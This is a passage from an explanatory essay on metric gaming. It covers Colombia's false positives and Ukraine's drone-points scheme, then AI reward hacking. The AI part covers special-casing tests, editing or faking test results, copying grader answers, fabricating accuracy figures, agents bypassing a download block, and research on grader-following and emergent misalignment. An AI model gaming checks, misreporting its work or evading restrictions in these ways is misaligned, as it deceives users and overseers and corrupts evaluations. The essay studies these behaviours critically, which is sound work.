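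These admissions are valuable because they come from men who helped run the system, but those men also had something to gain. Officers who tell the truth and accept responsibility can avoid prison, while those who refuse risk up to twenty years, according to Infobae's *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). Some victims' families complain that the court has relied too heavily on former soldiers' testimony without checking it. The strongest evidence is therefore the agreement among the confessions, the graves, the army's own documents and data that a Jesuit centre gathered long before the court existed.

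In October 2026 the court sentenced a retired colonel, Juan Carlos Figueroa, to six years and three months of detention for his part in 38 killings. It also ordered the state to revoke the medals he had won for operational results, according to Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses al coronel (r)* (2026).

### Ukraine: points for filmed strikes

Ukraine also rewards its units for killing enemy soldiers, but it asks for more evidence. Under its "Army of Drones: Bonus" scheme, also called ePoints, units upload video of each strike, usually filmed by a drone. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv use the footage to verify each hit, decide whether the unit damaged or destroyed its target, and award points. The analysts have the final say on what the footage shows, although the unit still gathers the evidence of its own success.

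Points depend on the target. At the time of the BBC's report, destroying a multiple rocket launcher earned up to 50 points, destroying a tank earned 40 and damaging one earned 20, according to Brave1, a body that brings together government and military experts. The analysts also give ten times as many points for capturing a Russian soldier as for killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. In Colombia, by contrast, a soldier testified that one brigade commander had told his men to talk to him about killings, not captures. A live prisoner is also harder to fake than a dead guerrilla, because he can say who he is.

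The planners change these values as the war changes. When Russia began sending small groups forward on foot or on motorbikes, the planners raised the value of killing a soldier from two points to six. If a tank was worth 40 points throughout, a unit that had needed twenty kills to match one tank now needed seven. The planners can therefore correct a value that draws effort to the wrong targets, which the American command could not do because its count gave every body the same value.

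Units at first converted their points into cash, which many spent on equipment. The government has since been connecting the scheme to an online shop, Brave1 Market, where units can choose from more than 1,600 products, including drones and unmanned vehicles for evacuating the wounded. The defence ministry pays the manufacturers. A soldier from one mechanised brigade told the BBC that his exhausted comrades found the rewards "a decent motivation", and another said the scheme helped his unit replace what it lost.

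Rewarding units with equipment gives them less reason to seek points for private gain than holidays or promotion would, although a commander with a high total may still impress his superiors. It may also favour units that already have many points, because they can exchange them for drones that help them win more. A unit that mostly holds trenches or carries out the wounded may do equally important work but produce few videos of destroyed targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict some neglect of such work, but the BBC's report does not provide evidence either way.

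The main claims for the scheme come from Mykhailo Fedorov, who devised it and was minister of digital transformation when the BBC interviewed him. He said that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part, that their videos gave the government good data for its decisions, and that changes in point values visibly changed motivation. If the last claim is right, units respond to the score, so the choice of values matters, but this doesn't show that the scheme has made the army more effective. Drones may destroy more targets only because Ukraine has more drones, and high participation is mainly evidence that units want the equipment.

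The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed replies. A soldier with the callsign Snake said that points would not stop people from deserting. Another, who gave his name as Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and would attack an already disabled vehicle to earn more points. He also found it morally dubious to turn death into profit.

As Dymytro's complaint shows, footage can prove that a drone hit a vehicle but may not settle which of two attacking units stopped it. Another hit may also be worthwhile, because the Russians could otherwise recover and repair a damaged vehicle. A second strike becomes substitution when, to score more easily, a unit uses a drone on a wreck that no longer matters while a more dangerous target escapes.

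One soldier's testimony cannot establish how often this happens. The analysts in Kyiv could better judge, because they review thousands of hits a day from nearly all the fighting units. They could match videos by time and place to measure what share of strikes landed on vehicles that had already stopped moving, then check whether that share rises when a damaged vehicle becomes worth more points.

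## How training teaches a system to exploit its score

The Colombian soldiers who reported murdered civilians as guerrillas knew exactly what their superiors counted. A computer program can learn an exploit without knowing what is counted, because training selects behavior that scores well.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a program to write code, and scores each attempt 1 if it passes the automated tests and 0 if it fails. The attempts differ because the program chooses its output partly at random, and each round of training makes attempts like those that passed more likely.

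At first, one attempt in a thousand contains a command that stops the code before the tests can run, and the testing software records this as a pass. Twenty per cent of the other attempts pass. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of the exploit grow fivefold with each round of training. It makes up 11 per cent of attempts after three rounds and 76 per cent after five. Over the five rounds, the developer sees the pass rate rise from 20 to 81 per cent. But unless the other attempts have improved, the share of attempts that contain working code has fallen from 20 to 5 per cent.

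Real algorithms take smaller steps, and honest attempts usually improve, so an exploit may spread slowly or not at all. If honest attempts passed 90 per cent of the time, the exploit would need about 66 rounds, instead of five, to reach half of all attempts. It has the greatest advantage on tasks the program can't yet do. Training also can't reward an exploit that the program never tries.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) considers it almost a tautology that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat. Evidence is needed on how often programs find exploits and how far a learned exploit spreads beyond the tasks where it was learned. Older programs usually found exploits by accident. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent language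 models often reason about how developers will evaluate them and then choose an exploit on purpose. Training rewards a successful exploit in the same way whether it was found by accident or chosen deliberately.

### The boat and the claw

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

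A year later, another experiment used human judgement as the score. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The person saw the scene from only one angle, and the program learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

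The boat did hit its targets, and the British gunners did fire their shells. But the claw produced misleading evidence, although the program learned about its viewers only through their choices.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells both stories in a collection of 26 cases, 16 of which have new first-hand accounts. The researchers chose cases for being surprising, so the collection shows how varied exploits are but not how common they are.

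### Flawed scores and faulty environments

Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a flawed score from exploits of a faulty environment (the simulated world or computer system in which a program acts). With a flawed score, the program follows the rules, but the score rewards the wrong thing, as in the boat race. With a faulty environment, the score may be sensible, but a bug or missing restriction lets the program earn it without doing the task.

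Programs trained on battles from the computer game *StarCraft II* found an exploit of each kind. In one set of experiments, the researchers rewarded the programs for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies could regrow their shields, so the programs stopped finishing them off and instead let the shields recover, then damaged them again for more reward. The game worked as its makers intended. The fault was that the researchers had rewarded damage when they wanted victories.

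In other experiments, which gave no such intermediate rewards, the programs learned to move their units out of the area where the simulator gave them control. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought the battle for them, so the programs seemed to be learning to win. Winning was the right thing to reward here, but the simulator let the programs earn that reward from the built-in player's wins.

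The difference matters mainly for repairs. Developers can correct a flawed score by rewarding something else, whereas a faulty environment usually needs a bug fix or a new restriction. But the categories overlap. The researchers changed the simulator to stop the built-in player from taking over, but they could have subtracted points whenever it took over. Dharna and colleagues would then have counted the case as a flawed score.

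A program trained on the dungeon game *NetHack* found a stranger exploit. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which made the game's hero hallucinate. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the hero looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. This happened in 40 per cent of its games, a far higher success rate than earlier programs had achieved. Those programs had not discovered the exploit. The researchers suspected that theirs did because they also rewarded it for what a language model rated as progress in the game, which made it explore more thoroughly. If they were right, a task that has resisted exploits so far may still be open to them if a program explores thoroughly enough.

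Training can also steer a program away from an exploit when doing the task properly earns more reward. In *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and making tools, a program could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by opening the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. It earned the reward for the item but couldn't use it. One program, which had started by imitating a broad range of human play, learned this exploit and never made even a wooden pickaxe. Another, which had started by imitating the first few minutes of games, when people make basic tools, did not get stuck on the exploit, because real tools gave it access to later items with larger rewards.

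### When approval supplies the score

Developers of language models often use predicted approval as the score, and the same cycle can then amplify a small bias in that score until it dominates the model's output. Before ChatGPT existed, a team at OpenAI trained a language model against a reward model that favoured positive text and rated weddings especially highly. The language model learned to steer its stories towards a wedding party from every opening that testers tried, and in at least one case it ended the story and began a new one about a wedding. This is an extreme example of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues later measured.

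OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a milder case that reached ChatGPT's users. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The first clear clue to the cause came with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and answers in this style made up 2.5 per cent of all answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per answer in this style as in the rest.

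In training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Its investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward tended to favour the answers containing those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had not intended this. Some playful answers happened to mention goblins and scored well, so the model mentioned goblins more often.

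The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy style. The reward applied only when the instructions asked for that style, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also used its models' answers as examples to imitate in further training, so the habit could carry over from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so its training examples contained many such mentions. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

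This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI is reporting on its own product and describes no comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward. Such a comparison would show how much of the habit came from that reward and how much from other rewards that also happened to favour goblins.

### A shortcut learned from labelled X-rays

A system can learn to exploit its score without trying any actions. In *supervised learning*, developers show a program examples with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to those answers. If something irrelevant to the task helps predict the answers, the program may learn to use it.

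Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied programs that looked for signs of pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A program could therefore do well by recognising which hospital an image came from instead of examining the lungs.

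The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a program rates a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Rating the images only by hospital scored 0.861. A program trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. On images from the third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

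Another program, which the researchers trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital. This showed only that the information was there. To find out whether the pneumonia programs used it, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent had pneumonia overall. They then varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals:

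| Patients with pneumonia in the set | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the programs scored on images from the same hospitals, but they did no better in Indiana. They may even have done worse there, though the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to tell. The gap between the two columns is much clearer evidence. Since the researchers changed only where the sick patients came from, the gap shows that the programs were using the hospital to make their predictions.

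All of these scores come from images the programs had not seen in training. Testing on new images from the same hospitals could not reveal the shortcut, because it worked equally well on them.

### Training with and without an exploit

Developers often train coding agents on real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix and has to fix the bug itself. But the original fix is usually public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so an agent with internet access may be able to look it up.

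Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen language models, had tried to prevent this by removing the links to GitHub and the later versions of the code from the agent's copy. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how, as reinforcement learning continued, the agents reconnected their copies to GitHub or downloaded the project again. The Qwen team did not want to cut off the internet, which agents also need to read documentation and install software, so it blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a term such as "git" or "curl", which can be used to download code. It also told the agent that the action was prohibited.

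The team trained agents with and without this block and tracked both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs. Without the block, the agents learned to retrieve the fixes as they became more capable, so the score no longer distinguished an agent that could repair a bug from one that could find someone else's repair. The team inspected the agents' work by hand and found that, with the block, this behaviour had effectively disappeared. The average number of turns per task also rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as an ability to do longer pieces of work.

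This is good evidence that the opportunity to exploit a score affects what a model learns. But it covers only one model and one kind of exploit, and inspectors can miss exploits they don't recognise. It also doesn't show what a model would learn from bugs with no published fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar exploits outside Qwen's training. In another team's experiments, models retrieved fixes from a project's stored history or copied working code from leftover folders.

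*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) presents evidence on how learning to exploit a score affects a model's skill. The researchers trained two small Qwen models in a coding environment that they had deliberately made easy to exploit. Without a countermeasure, the smaller model ended up exploiting the environment 79 per cent of the time and scored 11.5 on a set of LeetCode programming problems. When the researchers adjusted how much credit training gave each attempt, to discourage exploits, the rate fell to 18.1 per cent and the score rose to 20.1. The larger model also exploited the environment less after the adjustment, and its score rose from 14.0 to 24.5. The exploit rates don't generalize, because models would probably cheat less in an environment that was harder to exploit, but the results suggest that a model rewarded for the exploit gets less practice at the task.

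### Does training make a model follow the grader?

A model can score well because it tries to do what its users want, or because it tries to satisfy the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so training rewards them equally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about the grader.

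Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. If a model acts to satisfy the grader, the copies should behave differently.

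The documents had to describe two parties who disagree, because in early experiments a model that read about only one party's taste often assumed that others shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's preference to please its users.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke its promise:

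| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the first belief changed little. The second belief made it honest in most cases, even though the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

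A model might also become better at acting on any belief as it trains, whether or not the belief concerns the grader. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. Some habits are much more common than others to begin with, so the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages. If a model makes a choice with probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and the measure of grader-following is

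log-odds when the grader favours the choice and the other party opposes it − log-odds when the two positions are reversed.

On average, this gap grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. A general improvement in acting on beliefs should have affected these pairs too.

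The method also gave the right answer in cases where the researchers already knew it. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the behaviour of a version trained to reward hack by 86.

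We can only ask whether the hotel cleaner would have worked differently under another measure, but researchers can copy a trained system and run something close to that comparison. These results show that the late version of o3 often did what it predicted would score well when that conflicted with what it predicted its developers wanted. But all the o3 versions came from one training run, which aimed at improving the model's abilities and included no safety training. The results therefore do not show how the released o3 behaves, or whether a model with safety training throughout would follow the grader as much. The researchers limit their claims to the coding situations they tested, and the increase was stronger in some than in others.

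### From exploits to other misconduct

A model that learns to exploit its score on one task can go on to do so on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in an environment with an exploitable check, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and tested them on a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B's reward-hacking rate on those problems rose from 3 per cent before this training to 38 per cent after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 per cent after the examples but rose to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. The exploits on the programming problems differed from those in the training environment, so the models had not merely memorised a trick.

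In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with three known weaknesses. A model could end its program before the tests checked anything, return an object that tested as equal to every correct answer, or alter the test report to show a pass. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

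Højmark and colleagues suggest that this may happen because such models learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. The spread also shrinks if developers tell the model during training that exploits are allowed, so it seems to depend on what the model learns about breaking rules as well as on the exploit itself.

The result shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not that it will do so in a model with a different starting point or other training tasks. A later study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built open-source environments with the same three weaknesses. The "(Some)" in its title indicates that it claims to reproduce only part of the effect.

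Even between coding problems, how readily reward hacking spreads varies by model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers expected, perhaps because it tends not to spread between problems in the Qwen 3 models they used. When they instead trained models directly on examples, reward hacking spread much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The smaller increase for Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code* is consistent with this, although that model eventually learned to exploit unfamiliar problems.

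## How AI agents pass the check without doing the job

Exploits that a model learns in training can reappear in real work. A person describes to a coding agent what the software should do, and the agent's success is usually measured with automated tests. The tests cover only a few of the cases the description applies to, so code can pass every test and still not do what the person asked.

Suppose a courier company asks an agent for a function that prices parcels at £3 plus £2 per kilogram. One test checks that a 1-kilogram parcel costs £5, and another that a 4-kilogram parcel costs £11. The agent writes this:

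```python
def price(kg):
    if kg == 1:
        return 5
    if kg == 4:
        return 11
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, but the code charges nothing for parcels of any other weight. This is *special-casing*, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

An agent can also *alter the check*, for instance by changing what a test expects or by making the testing program always report a pass. It can *look up the answer*, perhaps in a folder where the company's programmers left a finished version of the function. The company then gets a working function but doesn't learn whether the agent could have written one. Or the agent can *claim work it has not done*, for instance by telling the company that all the tests pass when it hasn't run them. A false claim can succeed even where there are no tests, if the user relies on the agent's report.

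### What METR found in 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, noticed in 2025 that some models were getting impossibly high scores on its programming and research tasks. Its June report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, was the first broad record of the problem in recent language models. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3, which Højmark and colleagues later studied.

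In one task, o3 had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the right answer to check the result against, and o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it. The code also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to produce the correct answer almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined the equality test so that comparing its output with the right answer always produced a match. In a third, it replaced the function that marked programming-contest entries with one that always gave full marks.

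METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, the rate was about 30 per cent, more than 43 times as high, and on one problem o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 found exploits more easily in RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there. But the RE-Bench problems may also have been harder, and METR ran the agent with different software.

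METR also searched the two collections differently. In RE-Bench, it read every run of the tasks where suspiciously high scores had turned out to be hacks. In HCAST, it read only the runs that another AI model had flagged. METR thinks it may have missed many cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". The "no" suggests metric gaming, though an answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what shaped the code. Better evidence comes from o3's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself as it works. OpenAI used a classifier that METR had built to search the chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries, and shared the 15 that the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 random ones. METR confirmed that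 the flagged passages discussed exploits in much the same terms as o3's visible output.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned an exploit in most runs when told to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack. It planned one in 14 of the 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR concedes that o3 may have recognised that story as contrived.

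o3 got no reward for a high score in these tests, so METR treats the cheating as a habit from training. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a place that didn't contain any. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but admitted that it was debatable whether they were cheating.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids such judgements by altering the tests so that they contradict the written task. If the price in the courier company's description was still £2 per kilogram but a test required £12 for the 4-kilogram parcel, an honest agent would fail, so any agent that passed would have broken the instructions.

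They did this to LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in larger projects. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected value. In the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted another, so the same input had to give two different results. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong one.

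GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, sometimes writing code that counted how often the tests had called it so that it could give one answer on the first call and the other on the second.

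The wording of the instructions mattered far more here than in METR's experiment. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when told to follow the description and leave the tests unchanged. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. The difference from METR's results may be because the strict prompt gave the models something else to do, whereas METR's instructions only ruled out cheating. The tasks also differed, and the prompt had less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one.

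Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase they could submit to call for a human and end the task. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

The instructions told agents whether to follow the test or the description when the two conflicted, so the high rates are good evidence that agents often put passing the tests ahead of following instructions. The rates don't show how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. The agents were in much the same position as the American officers with too little time for their mandatory training, except that the agents lost nothing by admitting they had fallen short.

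### Shortcuts beside an honest route

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The tasks involved cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Thaman recorded every command an agent ran and every file it read or wrote. He checked the results separately on hidden data, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

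In one task, an agent had to search a large log for entries that met certain conditions, which took about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, an agent had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and worked out that the script never opened the trained program. It then submitted an empty file and made up plausible accuracy figures. In its reasoning, the model described this as a sensible response to limited time.

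Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The rate rose on these for all 13 models, for example from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model that doesn't exploit easy tasks may therefore still exploit hard ones, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own.

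There is another reason to be cautious about the small percentages. Each model did ten examples of six steps in each family of tasks, so one exploit would be 1.7 per cent of its 60 steps in that family. Yet some of the reported rates for a single family are 0.4 or 0.5 per cent, so they can't be simple shares of those steps. The large gaps between models are more trustworthy than the ranking of models with rates near zero.

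Thaman then hardened the environment by moving the grader's files out of reach, checking each step and rejecting malformed output. The average rate of exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely moved from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so most of the agents that had taken shortcuts could apparently have done the work. But the original environment was loosely guarded because Thaman wanted it to resemble common practice, and by the time the study appeared, developers had released newer models than any of the 13 tested.

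### Looking up a fix that already exists

When a test is built from a real bug, the fix is usually on the internet, a weakness that Qwen's agents exploited in training. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, investigated how much this affects published scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a later collection of real bugs, by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor did not see which attempts had passed.

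Of the successful attempts, 63 per cent were judged to have retrieved the known fix. Across all attempts, the model found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent and in the project's stored history in 9 per cent. In one task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with the copy of the program already on its machine, but the bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

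Cursor then removed the project history and blocked most internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If 63 per cent of its successes were retrieved, they accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking the lookups lowered the score by only 14. Opus 4.8 could therefore probably have fixed most of those bugs itself or remembered the fixes from its training. The retrievals inflated the score by much less than the 63 per cent figure suggests.

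Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it has its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and argues for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But it also reported a larger drop for Composer, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, and wrote that it no longer considers the ordinary score reliable for that model.

Whether looking up a fix is substitution depends on what the person who assigned the task wants. A user who wants a bug fixed may be happy that the agent found a published fix, as long as it works, but a tester who wants to know whether the agent can fix unfamiliar bugs has learned very little.

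Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) tracked this behaviour across successive models in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and used AI judges to review 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had used a specific exploit, had chosen it knowingly, and had affected or tried to affect its grade, which is close to the definition of metric gaming. When an agent wrote the required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the grader missed the error, the pass was undeserved but did not count as a violation.

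These are the shares of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation:

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The recent fall partly reflects how the researchers counted. A model that stops looking up fixes will fail some tasks it used to pass, and those tasks drop out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67 per cent, so this explains only a small part of the fall. A more serious problem is that the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to project histories. Luo and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the newest models are better behaved. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the highest rate was about 13 per cent.

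### Searching where there is nothing to find

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents would look for a way to cheat even when none was available. The study used 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. The agents had no internet access, could not change any files, and worked with copies of the projects from which Gui had deleted all later versions.

Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The agents typically began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for a later fix, then its internal storage for deleted versions, and finally the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers. The Qwen team's experiment shows that such training can produce the habit, but Gui did not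 train these models and so could not test the explanation on them.

Some of the searches may also have been innocent. Gui puts inspecting the machine's installed software in the most serious category, but one of the tasks was to repair how a program connects to an installed library, and an honest programmer might inspect the same software to do that.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took the opposite approach and left the answers where agents could find them. They added a folder with the official solution and tests to each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. Monitoring software recorded whenever an agent opened those files, so nobody had to interpret its behaviour afterwards. These are the shares of runs in which each model opened them:

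| Model | No warning | Vague warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The figures for runs without a warning are hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as an instruction not to explore the folder, but its text only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, so the user could decide whether that mattered.

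The explicit ban is a clearer test. In one run, after executing the official solution, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule forbade reading the file but not running it. The British gunners who fired on schedule at an empty spot similarly followed the literal wording of their orders.

Roth and colleagues also tested all the models except Gemini on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, the four cheated on between 78 and 100 per cent of the impossible tasks. On *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), where OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents had earlier reward hacked, the four did so at most 2 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A single cheating rate for a model therefore means little without details of the task and the available exploits.

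### One model, three measurements

Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR sums up those abilities by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

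METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. This was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

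None of the three methods is neutral. Counting a cheating run as a failure gives too little credit to a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives too much to one that couldn't. Telling these cases apart would require honest attempts, which the model didn't make. METR called none of the figures robust, and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

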